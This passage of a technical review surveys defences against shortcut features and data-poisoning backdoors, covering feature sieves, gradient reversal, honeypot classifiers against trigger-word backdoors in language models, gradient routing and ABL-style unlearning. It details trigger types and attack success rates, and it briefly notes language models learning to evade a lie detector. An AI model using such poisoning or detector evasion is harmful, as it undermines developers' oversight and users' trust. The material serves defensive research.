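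The 30-point gain on BAR probably overstates what the sieve contributes. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) reports 68.00% for ordinary training on a version of BAR in which 1% of the training images lack the usual link between label and background. That is higher than the sieve's 65.75% with no such images, though the set-ups may differ in other ways. In Tiwari and Shenoy's comparison, ordinary training after self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without their labels, reached 60.88%. The sieve started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and it is unclear from their paper whether the network that scored 35.32% did too. A few exceptions in the training data or better starting features could account for much of the gain.

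The tuned head positions were also not always shallow in the usual sense. The search put the head after the first of ResNet-18's four stages on NICO, the second on BAR and CelebA, and the third on ImageNet-9. The sieve therefore worked best there when it removed features three-quarters of the way through the network.

Tiwari and Shenoy plotted each feature's decodability across training epochs, with and without the sieve. They measured decodability by freezing the network and training a new linear classifier to predict the feature from a given layer. Under ordinary training on CelebA, gender was easier to decode than hair colour. With the sieve, gender became harder to decode, especially in the upper layers, and hair colour became the easier of the two. In heat maps, the image regions that mattered most to the network also moved from the background to the animal or person.

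There are few independent tests of the sieve. Joshi, Shah and Verma (2025) propose a modified sieve in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, but they test it on their own dataset, so their work doesn't confirm the benchmark results.

### A weaker result on composite images

In real photographs, nobody can fully separate the shortcut from the intended feature. Tiwari and Shenoy therefore also used two artificial datasets in which either of two features was enough to classify every training image. One contains the digit 0 in red and the digit 1 in green, and the other contains composites of a digit and a photograph of a car or truck. They shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to measure how accurately the network classified them using the other. With two classes, guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

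| Images | Training | Accuracy with the shortcut shuffled | Accuracy with the intended feature shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (shortcut: colour) | Ordinary | 56.96% | 92.21% |
| Coloured digits (shortcut: colour) | Feature sieve | 99.54% | 58.14% |
| Digits with photographs (shortcut: digit) | Ordinary | 58.14% | 100% |
| Digits with photographs (shortcut: digit) | Feature sieve | 62.37% | 48.93% |

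The sieve worked almost perfectly on the coloured digits but only partly on the composites. There, the network stopped using the digit, since its accuracy fell to chance when the digit was the only clue left, but it hardly learned to use the photograph. Its accuracy rose from 58.14% to 62.37%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of the sieve's result (4.62 points). Shah and colleagues reached 95.4% with a network trained on the photographs alone.

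Part of that 62.37% also comes from how Tiwari and Shenoy chose the settings. They tuned each network on validation images in which they had shuffled the unwanted feature. Ordinary training scored 58.14% when they shuffled the digits in those images and 49.20% when they shuffled the photographs instead. The choice of validation images therefore accounts for about nine of the 13 points between 49.20% and 62.37%, and the forgetting accounts for about four.

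The two datasets probably differ in how hard the remaining feature is to learn. Without colour, a network only has to tell a zero from a one, which is easier than telling a car from a truck, as it must without the digit. On the composites, the sieve made the digit harder to decode in the early layers and the photograph easier to decode in the later ones, but this wasn't enough for good predictions. Removing a shortcut gives the network a chance to learn another feature, but it still has to learn that feature from the main loss.

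### Gradient reversal

An older technique, gradient reversal, also uses a head's gradient to remove information from the trunk. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced it for networks that have to work on images from different sources, or domains. A head learns to predict which domain an image came from. A layer between the trunk and the head passes activations forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The head's weights move to lower its loss, while the trunk's move to raise it:

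$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{main}} - \lambda \nabla_\theta L_{\text{aux}})$$

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes its goal as learning features that help with the task but are the same in every domain. *Multi-layer Domain Adaptation for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) attaches a domain head to each of several layers and uses larger heads at deeper layers, since deeper features take more processing to read.

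On Waterbirds, the head would learn to predict the background instead of the domain, so someone would have to label the background of each training photograph. Boland and colleagues point out that adversarial methods like this often need explicit labels for the source of bias, and that their competing objectives can make training unstable. Medical data has many possible shortcuts that are hard to identify in advance, so nobody may know what to label. The feature sieve needs only the task labels, but its head must be weak so that it doesn't pick up features of the bird as well. A head that predicts the background can be as powerful as needed, because it can get better at that task without learning more about the bird.

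Reversing the gradient of a head trained on task labels would have a different effect from the forgetting loss. In a task with two classes, when the head gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, its ordinary loss has a slope of −0.05 with respect to that class's score, while the forgetting loss has a slope of 0.45. Reversal therefore barely affects the photographs that the head classifies most confidently. Once the head is wrong, reversal pushes it further towards the wrong answer, with increasing force. This doesn't remove the information, because the correct class can be inferred from a head that is always wrong by choosing the other class. The forgetting loss avoids this problem because it stops pushing when both classes have equal probabilities.

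### When the easy feature is the right one

Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature may be the best predictor available. If birds were always easier to recognise than backgrounds, the sieve would start by removing the bird features. To address this, they choose the settings by accuracy on validation data. In *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (2024), they explain that the search includes the option of no forgetting, so they expect the result to be at least as good as ordinary training.

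That expectation holds only for data like the validation set. If waterbirds appear on water there too, a network that relies on the water scores well, and tuning for accuracy does little to remove that reliance. In CelebA, conflicting examples make up 0.9% of the validation images, so raising accuracy on them from 52.52% to 88.04% would raise average accuracy by only 0.3 points. Tiwari and Shenoy instead tuned for accuracy averaged over groups defined by hair colour and gender, which gives the rare groups equal weight. Computing that average requires gender labels for the validation images, so the CelebA results depend on such labels just as DeDieR's do. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that other methods that avoid group labels in training also need them in validation to specify which biases to address.

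The BAR results partly answer this objection. In the first setting, the validation images came from the training set, where every background matches the activity. The search still selected forgetting, and the network reached 65.75% on new backgrounds. Perhaps a network forced to use more varied features also does slightly better on familiar backgrounds, as happened on ImageNet-9. With 20% of the test images as validation data, accuracy rose to 72.08%. So the sieve can help without validation data that exposes the shortcut, but it works better with such data.

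The validation set determines which feature the method treats as the shortcut. When Tiwari and Shenoy shuffled the digits instead of the colours in the coloured-digit validation images, the same method produced a network that relied on colour. It scored 99.64% with the digits shuffled and 52.44% with the colours shuffled. Depending on the validation set in this way is dangerous if an attacker can poison it.

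Another difficulty is that shallow layers contain good features as well as shortcuts. In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected networks of three to five layers on coloured digits. Colour became easier to decode first in all of them, as the sieve's premise predicts. Later in training, though, the digit was easier to decode in the three-layer network than in the five-layer one. They argue that each extra layer tends to discard complex features faster than simple ones. Their method trains a shallow and a deep network together and uses the *deep* one to capture the shortcut.

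This doesn't directly contradict Tiwari and Shenoy, because a short network differs from the early layers of a long one. But it fits their observation that an ordinary network's early layers encode the car or truck to some extent, while its later layers lose that information. A head on an early layer might learn to use both features, and the forgetting loss would then damage the useful car-or-truck feature.

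### Erased, or hidden from one classifier

A head whose output is uniform can't read the shortcut, but another classifier may still be able to. Suppose that a trunk produces two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that $s$ is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. At first, $h_1 = s$ and $h_2 = 0$. The head computes $h_1 - h_2$, and a positive score means "waterbird". A forgetting step lowers the first activation's response to the background and raises the second's by the same amount, until the two are equal:

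$$(h_1, h_2) = (s,\ 0) \;\rightarrow\; (s/2,\ s/2)$$

The head's score is now zero for every photograph, which gives equal probabilities and the lowest possible forgetting loss. However, $h_1 + h_2$ still equals $s$, so a new head that adds the activations can recover the background perfectly. The sieve's next round of head training could find this sum, and another forgetting step could remove it. But a real layer has thousands of activations, so the information can remain in many more ways. The later layers can also extract much more complex features than the auxiliary head can, and training on the main loss encourages them to recover the shortcut in any form.

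Elazar and Goldberg (2018) measured this effect for gradient reversal in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a small language network on about 166,000 tweets to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, while an adversarial head tried to predict the author's race, which the dataset infers from location and wording. Both races were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. After 50 epochs, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, and the information seemed to be gone. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

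The same thing happened with other tasks and attributes:

| Main task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweet | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

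Adversarial training removed some information in every case, but for gender and age it removed only about two of the nine or ten points above chance.

Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. On the first task, larger hidden layers didn't reduce the leak. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten, the main task no longer trained. Elazar and Goldberg also tried a method close to a single round of the sieve, letting the adversary learn for several epochs before its gradient reached the network, and found no further improvement. They conclude that the adversary's score during training "cannot be trusted" and that a separately trained classifier must check it.

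Tiwari and Shenoy's decodability curves are a check of this kind, because they come from newly trained classifiers. Those classifiers were linear, though, and a stronger one, such as Elazar and Goldberg's with its hidden layer, might find more of the shortcut. The evidence is better for the composites, where the network's own predictions fell to chance when only the digit was informative, so whatever remained of the digit did not affect its answers. Engineers who use a sieve should run both tests rather than rely on the auxiliary head's output.

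Without these checks, removal can make the problem worse. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that adversarial removal left part of a spurious concept in place and could make a classifier start using a concept it had not used. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that some language models trained against a detector become more honest, while others learn wording that the detector misses.

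Even thorough erasure may not improve predictions. LEACE removes the information about a labelled concept that a linear classifier could use. *UNMASK* (2026) tested it on MultiNLI, where negation words are the shortcut. On BERT, worst-group accuracy was 35.18% with LEACE and 62.07% with ordinary training. On RoBERTa, it was 71.26% with both. A method that retrained only BERT's final head scored 37.93%, so part of the problem may lie in BERT's existing activations. Negation is also part of what a sentence means, and a network that can't represent it will misread some sentences.

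## Letting a side classifier learn the backdoor and then discarding it

Erasing a feature from the trunk is hard, partly because training on the main loss keeps putting it back. Some backdoor defences leave the feature in place and try to control which part of the network learns to act on it. They add a small classifier, get it to learn the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, and remove it after training. The small classifier is meant to learn the backdoor so that the main network doesn't, which researchers call absorption.

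The side classifier can keep the backdoor out of the main head only if something connects their training. If each simply has its own loss, the main head's gradient doesn't depend on what the side classifier has learned, and the main head will pick up the backdoor anyway. To connect them, a defender can use the side classifier's predictions to drop suspect examples from the main head's loss, combine the two sets of predictions before computing the loss, or block some of the gradients directly.

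### The honeypot

Tang and colleagues drop suspect examples. Their honeypot classifier takes its input from the first layer of a pretrained language model. It has the same design as the classifiers they trained on a frozen RoBERTa. On shallow layers, those classifiers fitted poisoned sentences easily but clean ones badly. Training lasts ten epochs, starting with a warm-up epoch for the honeypot.

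The honeypot minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss. If $p$ is the probability it gives to an example's label, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}$$

where $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger values, the gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by $p^q$:

$$\nabla L_{\text{GCE}} = p^q \, \nabla L_{\text{CE}}$$

With $q = 0.5$, the factor is 0.71 for an example at $p = 0.5$ and 0.95 for one at $p = 0.9$. Tang and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to confident examples, which is true only relative to ordinary cross-entropy. The ordinary slope at the labelled class's score has size $1 - p$, so the products are as follows:

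| Probability on the label | Ordinary slope | Factor $p^{0.5}$ | Slope with the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

An example at 0.5 still moves the honeypot almost four times as much as one at 0.9. The biggest change is at the top of the table, where an example the honeypot gets badly wrong loses 90% of its influence. Film reviews that the shallow classifier can't classify therefore have little effect on its weights, and the sentences it has begun to recognise by their trigger count for more. When Tang and colleagues raised $q$ from 0.1 to 0.7, the honeypot fitted the poisoned sentences faster and the clean ones less well. Very large values of $q$ made training unstable, so they settled on 0.5.

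### A poisoned review and a clean one

The main head's training depends on a ratio of losses:

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell_H(x)}{\bar{\ell}_T}$$

The numerator is the honeypot's cross-entropy on example $x$, and the denominator is the main head's average cross-entropy over the last 100 training steps. The main head learns from $x$ only if $W(x)$ is above a threshold, normally 0.1. (The paper calls the cut-off a sign function but specifies outputs between 0 and 1, so a suspect example gets a weight of 0, not −1.)

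Suppose that the warm-up has just ended and the main head is still guessing between "positive" and "negative", with an average loss of 0.69. A negative review contains the trigger word "bb" and the attacker's label, "positive". The honeypot gives that label a probability of 0.99. It gives an ordinary positive review a probability of 0.6 for its correct label. The ratios are

$$W_{\text{poisoned}} = \frac{-\ln 0.99}{0.69} \approx 0.015, \qquad W_{\text{clean}} = \frac{-\ln 0.6}{0.69} \approx 0.74$$

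The main head skips the poisoned review and learns from the clean one. At this stage the threshold corresponds to a honeypot probability of about 0.93, so the main head also skips any clean review that the honeypot classifies with at least that probability.

If the main head's average loss later falls to 0.05 while the honeypot's loss on the poisoned review stays at 0.01, the ratio rises to 0.2 and the review enters the main head's training. The defence therefore holds only if the honeypot's loss on poisoned reviews keeps falling. Another version tracks the main head's loss separately for each example. If the main head classifies the review correctly, its prediction differs from the attacker's label, so its loss on that review stays high and the ratio falls. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between these versions. Tang and colleagues' explanation of why the defence stabilises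 relies on per-example losses, but the 100-step window suggests an average across examples, because an epoch is longer than 100 steps and each review appears only once per epoch.

### What the honeypot achieves

With RoBERTa on SST-2, the film-review dataset, moderate fitting was the best of five other defences against every trigger. It limits a model's capacity and training so that the model learns only the task.

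| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | Moderate fitting | Honeypot | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless word | 100% | 16.35% | 6.56% | 94.61% | 93.71% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 100% | 52.15% | 7.71% | 94.38% | 92.39% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 60.52% | 20.87% | 93.92% | 93.15% |
| Changed syntax | 100% | 59.11% | 22.90% | 94.49% | 93.34% |

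A model with 93–94% accuracy mislabels 6–7% of ordinary reviews, so the first two attack success rates are about as low as they can go. With the other two triggers, more than a fifth of triggered reviews still get the attacker's label. Some of these may be ordinary classification errors, since rewriting a review in biblical style can blur its meaning. Testing an unpoisoned model on the same rewritten reviews would show how many are.

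The paper reports contradictory results for the style trigger at different poisoning rates. Its text states that attack success stays below 15%, but its table lists 23.95% when 7.5% of the data is poisoned and 28.70% at 12.5%. The text is probably wrong, because the main result of 20.87% at a 5% rate agrees with the table. The table also suggests that the defence weakens as an attacker adds more rewritten sentences. With the word trigger, attack success stayed between 6% and 8% at every rate.

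The honeypot works better on shallower layers, as the frozen experiment would suggest. For the word trigger, attack success stayed below 10% when the honeypot was on any layer from 0 to 3, and rose noticeably from layer 4 to layer 6.

The defence is also sensitive to its threshold, as these SST-2 results show:

| Threshold | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.57% | 93.71% | 93.32% | 83.54% | 67.10% |
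| Attack success | 34.57% | 6.52% | 6.34% | 13.42% | 30.28% |

At 0.8, the main head's training initially excludes every review to which the honeypot assigns a probability above 0.57, leaving too little data to learn from. The 30% attack success at this setting probably reflects a poor classifier more than a backdoor, since the model also misclassifies a third of ordinary reviews.

The low end of the table is more worrying because clean accuracy is almost the same at 0.05 and 0.1, but attack success is five times as high at 0.05. Defenders don't know the trigger, so they can measure only clean accuracy and would miss the difference. Similarly, anyone who chose between 200 and 400 warm-up steps on SST-2 by clean accuracy would have picked the model with the backdoor. After 200 steps, clean accuracy was 94.72% and the attack succeeded every time. After 400 steps, clean accuracy was 94.50% and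 the attack succeeded 8.64% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether a defender needs a shallow classifier. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence designed for images, isolates the examples that the whole network learns fastest. When they adapted it to text, at most 15.6% of the examples in each isolated set were poisoned, and the word attack on SST-2 still succeeded 76.21% of the time. Pretrained language models tend to learn the task before the trigger, so an early drop in the whole model's loss is a poor sign of poisoning.

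The method also worked on images, using a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet with a honeypot at its first pooling layer. On CIFAR-10, it cut attack success from 100% to 8.81% for a white square trigger and to 10.81% for a black line trigger. Both triggers are simple, and the network again started with features organised by pretraining.

Discarding the honeypot after training removes only its own weights. If its gradients flowed into the shared layers during training, any changes they made there remain. Detaching the honeypot, which blocks those gradients, is therefore more cautious when the pretrained layers' features already let it detect the trigger.

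### Trapping the backdoor in the last layers

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, let the main head itself learn the backdoor and then throw it away. They divide an image classifier into a large trunk and a small main head with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The auxiliary head isn't a classifier here. It tries to reconstruct the original image from the trunk's activations. In the first stage, all three parts train together on the poisoned data, with the loss

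$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

In the second stage, the defender discards the reconstruction head, resets the main head to random weights, and retrains it on a small set of clean images while keeping the trunk frozen.

The reconstruction loss is meant to keep the trunk from specialising in the trigger. A trunk trained on poisoned data without it can lower its classification loss by treating a yellow square as direct evidence for "waterbird", and a new head trained on that trunk will inherit the evidence. Wang and colleagues report that retraining a small part of an ordinarily trained network fails for this reason. With the reconstruction loss, the trunk has to keep enough detail to reconstruct the whole image, so the link between the square and the label should form mostly in the unprotected head.

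The trunk still represents the trigger, because it has to reconstruct photographs that contain the yellow square. The new head should ignore the square because the clean images used to train it never pair a square with a label. The method therefore needs the clean set, but the set can be small because the head has few weights to learn. Wang and colleagues also use dropout and softened labels to limit overfitting.

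The experiments covered ten attacks on three image datasets, with networks trained from random weights. Compared with the best earlier defences, attack success was up to 20.57 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was 3.14 points higher on average. The 20.57-point reduction is the largest for any attack, so the typical reduction is smaller.

### A parallel branch

Zhu and colleagues needed a method that works without clean data or pretraining. They used a small parallel branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, with one convolutional block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution. Each block includes an attention step that highlights part of the image, which suits a trigger that looks the same in every poisoned image.

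In their first experiment, they averaged the two paths' probabilities and trained both on the result. A small calculation shows how this protects the main network. Suppose that for a poisoned photograph, the branch gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.9 and the main network gives it 0.1. With its own loss, the main network would have a slope of size 0.9 at that label's score. With the average, which is 0.5, the slope is

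$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1 \times (1 - 0.1)}{0.5} = 0.09$$

so the pressure to learn the trigger is ten times weaker. Zhu and colleagues measured how the gradients divided between the two paths under eight attacks. At the start they were equal. Within six epochs, the branch's gradient on poisoned images was more than 20 times the main network's for a corner patch, and more than 1,000 times for two clean-label attacks. On clean images the two stayed about equal.

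But Zhu and colleagues found that the main network eventually memorises the trigger as well. The averaging probably contributes, because even if the branch gives the attacker's label a probability near 1, the average can't get far above 0.5 until the main network also gives that label a substantial probability.

Averaging has a second drawback. The branch learns some easy clean images early on, and the main network then has little reason to learn them before the defender removes the branch. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to whichever path is less certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, $E = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, and set the main network's weight to

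$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{E_{\text{main}}}{E_{\text{main}} + E_{\text{branch}}}$$

In a two-class task, if the branch gives one class a probability of 0.99 and the main network gives it 0.6, the entropies are 0.056 and 0.673, and the main network's weight is 0.92. The main network itself therefore has to learn the image. The same rule pushes it to learn poisoned images, which is the opposite of what a defender wants, so the method needs another way to keep the trigger out of the main network.

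They add four losses for this after the first epoch. The first two push the two paths' features and predictions apart. The third pushes each path's features away from the other's class averages from the previous epoch, and the fourth keeps the branch's features close to its own class averages. Attack success averaged 90.79% over five attacks without these losses and 0.48% with all four, so the branch's early preference for triggers does not protect the main network by itself. Removing any one loss let an attack that slightly warps the whole image succeed at least 82% of the time, compared with 1.33% for the full method.

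The weights matter mainly for clean accuracy. Against the corner patch, fixed equal weights blocked the attack but lowered clean accuracy to 82.22%, compared with almost 90% for the entropy rule. Giving the main network a fixed weight of 0.9 raised accuracy to 88.71% but let the attack succeed 92.28% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues swapped the two entropy weights, so that the more certain path got more weight, the attack still failed and accuracy was 88.78%. Letting the weights vary by image seems to matter more than whether the more certain path gets the larger weight.

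With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the full method reduced attack success to about 1% or less for most of the ten attacks tested, four of them clean-label. Average clean accuracy was 89.40%, compared with 89.78% without a defence. On CIFAR-100, attack success averaged 0.01% over five attacks. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the defence lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, which matters to anyone who doesn't know whether their data is poisoned. The defence increased training time from 1,052 to 1,332 seconds. The method also reduced attack success from 97.27% to 0.08% when a pretrained vision transformer was fine-tuned on data that was 10% poisoned.

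By the end of training on CIFAR-10, the branch was almost purely a trigger detector. It gave the attacker's label to every triggered image and classified only about 10% of clean images correctly, the same as guessing. The drawback is that the loss is more complicated than the honeypot's, with a weight on the prediction term that Zhu and colleagues set differently for CIFAR-10 and for traffic signs.

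### Exits trained to disagree

Early exits, the shallow heads that save computation by classifying easy images, can also be used to trap a backdoor. *EarlyExodus* (Douch, Abid and colleagues, 2025) trains the early and final exits with a loss that makes them diverge. On a poisoned input, the early exit should give the attacker's label while the final exit gives the correct one. Kaya and colleagues observed the reverse in an ordinary network with a backdoor, so training has to create this disagreement.

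Douch and colleagues tested the method on three image architectures and three datasets. It lowered the average success rate of seven attacks to about 3% and reduced clean accuracy by less than two points. Because the early exit predicts the attacker's label, the method also identifies the target class, which the defender can use to search the training data. The main risk is that the divergence loss can't be limited to poisoned inputs, since they aren't identified in advance. When both exits classify a clean image correctly, pushing them to disagree makes one of them worse. The small loss of accuracy suggests that the final exit is mostly unaffected.

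The four defences make different demands:

| Defence | Where the backdoor should end up | Needs clean data? | Needs a pretrained model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot of Tang and colleagues | A classifier on layer 1 | No | Yes |
| Trap and Replace | The original main head | Yes, a small set | No |
| Parallel branch of Zhu and colleagues | A separate path from the input | No | No, but works with one |
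| EarlyExodus | An early exit | The abstract mentions none | The abstract mentions none |

The parallel branch is the best-supported method for a network trained from scratch on unchecked data. Someone fine-tuning a language model can use the simpler honeypot if the likely triggers are words or sentences. Trap and Replace suits a defender who can verify a few hundred or a few thousand images by hand.

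### Choosing which weights learn what

Gradient routing takes the same idea into language-model training, usually to isolate knowledge that developers may want to remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which weights each training example can update. If $a$ is a layer's activations and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros chosen for the example, the layer passes on

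$$m \cdot a + (1 - m) \cdot \text{stopgrad}(a)$$

The output is still $a$, but only activations whose mask is 1 pass a gradient back. Someone can reserve a group of neurons for one topic, send that topic's gradients through them and delete them after training.

Unlike a honeypot, routing needs someone to label the unwanted examples, and a developer with labels could instead leave those examples out of training. Routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to write about forests and trees, treating unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones. Whenever some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did, though the model also became worse at other stories.

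Their explanation is also called absorption. The labelled examples create useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons are also active on unlabelled examples and help predict them, which lowers the error and leaves the other neurons less to learn. This is the mechanism behind Zhu and colleagues' averaged predictions. A comparison with a rival design supports this explanation. In that design, a separate module processed only the labelled forest stories, and removing it removed the ability only when every forest story had a label.

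Absorption can also extend beyond the labelled topic. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one activation, that activation also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". This helps if the aim is to remove a broad capability using a few labels, but it shows that what gets removed is hard to control. In a 700-million-parameter model, they routed 20 virology-related tokens to reserved neurons. Deleting the neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general web text. After brief retraining on both kinds of text, the increases were 0.18 and 0.03.

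*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the separation cleaner. Its method backpropagates gradients normally, then zeroes the updates to weights that an example shouldn't change. On some examples known to be harmless, it also switches off the reserved weights so the network learns to work without them. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each block for Spanish.

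To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The researchers also checked the mechanism directly and found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the reserved weights, even without masking.

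This tolerance for missed examples would help against backdoors, because a detector rarely finds every poisoned example. A shallow head could supply rough labels, and routing could send the flagged examples to weights that the defender later deletes. But in the Spanish experiment the missed examples were a random sample. An attacker could choose triggers so that the missed examples look different from the flagged ones, and then the weights marked for deletion might not help to predict them.

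In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. Relearning biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects. A model that had been made to forget biology after training recovered it in 50 steps. These models are small, and the tests measured prediction loss, not dangerous capabilities.

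*Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses reserved neurons to isolate text that a model memorises because it appears repeatedly. This requires every repetition of a passage to activate the same neurons. The isolation worked less well when half of the repetitions carried inconsistent identifiers, so this method also depends on good labels, though of a different kind.

In more recent work at a larger scale, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and can switch each one on or off after training. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of the training data. One training run therefore replaces several, but it has to start from scratch.

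Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) remove that restriction for mixture-of-experts models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They add new experts to a finished model, train it so that hazardous knowledge moves into the new experts, and delete those experts. They then use a conventional unlearning method to clean up what remains in the other weights. On Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge was 32.4% after removal. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary data raised it to 42.8%. With the best conventional method, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

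## A second head that sorts and relabels the training data

The honeypot makes the main head skip suspect examples and lose whatever it could have learned from them. Jiang and colleagues try to recover some of this. In E2ABL, a second head, which they call a "backdoor supervisor", sorts the training set after every epoch, and the main head learns from the most suspect examples under new labels. The method builds on Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), an earlier defence with two authors in common.

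### Isolating what a network learns first

ABL relies on how quickly networks learn triggers. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 images with nine attacks. Under every attack, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and under six of them the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is harder to learn either works less well or needs more poisoned examples.

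They found that deleting the images with the lowest loss was not enough. Some poisoned images keep a high loss, and strong attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean images reach a low loss too. ABL therefore changes the loss for the first 20 of its 100 epochs to

$$\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

where $\ell$ is an example's ordinary cross-entropy. Once $\ell$ drops below 0.5, which happens when the network gives the label a probability above 0.61, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images should then stay near 0.5 while poisoned ones fall well below it. The push acts on poisoned images as well, and Li and colleagues explain only that their losses fall too fast for it to hold them. In practice it helped. With $\gamma = 0$, the lowest-loss images included many clean ones.

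After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining epochs, the network minimises its loss on the other 99% and maximises it on the isolated 1%. Most of the poisoned images are still in the 99%, but they share a target label with the isolated ones, so unlearning a few hundred can weaken the link between the trigger and that label for all of them. With half of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this cut the success rate of a corner-patch attack from 100% to 4.98%. With 70% poisoned, the Blend attack, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, still succeeded 62.28% of the time.

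Li and colleagues also tested relabelling, with 20% of the data isolated and a corner patch as the trigger. Attack success was 30.23% after shuffling the isolated images' labels, 11.21% after retraining from scratch without those images, and 3.04% after ABL's unlearning. Relabelling did worst in this test, but the shuffled labels were random, whereas E2ABL tries to find the correct ones.

### The E2ABL algorithm

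Jiang and colleagues use a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network with four stages of convolutional layers. The second head branches off after the second stage. Training goes as follows:

1. The second head trains by itself for two epochs on the whole training set, including the attacker's labels.
2. Every example gets a score for how steeply its loss at the second head has fallen.
3. The 20% of examples with the steepest falls form the suspect set, and the other 80% form the clean set.
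4. Within the suspect set, the 1% of all training examples with the steepest falls get new labels. The class that the second head predicts most often for them counts as the attacker's label. Each example's new label is the class that the main head considers most likely, leaving out the attacker's.
5. The main head trains for one epoch on the clean set and the relabelled examples. The second head trains on the suspect set with its original labels.
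6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until epoch 60, and the second head is then discarded.

The loss in step 5 has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{main}}(\text{clean}) + L_{\text{second}}(\text{suspect}) + L_{\text{main}}(\text{relabelled})$$

ABL maximises the loss on suspect examples. E2ABL instead minimises that loss at the second head, so this head absorbs the backdoor, much as the honeypot does.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 5,000 are poisoned at a rate of 10%. The suspect set contains 10,000 images. If the sorting is perfect, half of them are poisoned and half are easy clean images. In that epoch, the main head trains on the 40,000 images in the clean set and 500 relabelled images from the suspect set, but not on the other 9,500.

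Suppose the attacker's label is "airplane" and one of the 500 is a triggered photograph of a dog. If the main head gives "airplane" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "cat" 0.2, the photograph is relabelled "dog", the most probable class other than "airplane". With only two classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, relabelling would switch the label to the other class. The new labels are reliable only if the main head has learned the real task and not the backdoor. The first new labels must be close to random, because they come straight after a warm-up that trains only the second head.

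### Scoring two examples

The score adds up the changes in an example's loss from one epoch to the next and gives less weight to later changes:

$$\Delta\ell = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{L_i - L_{i-1}}{(i-1)^2}$$

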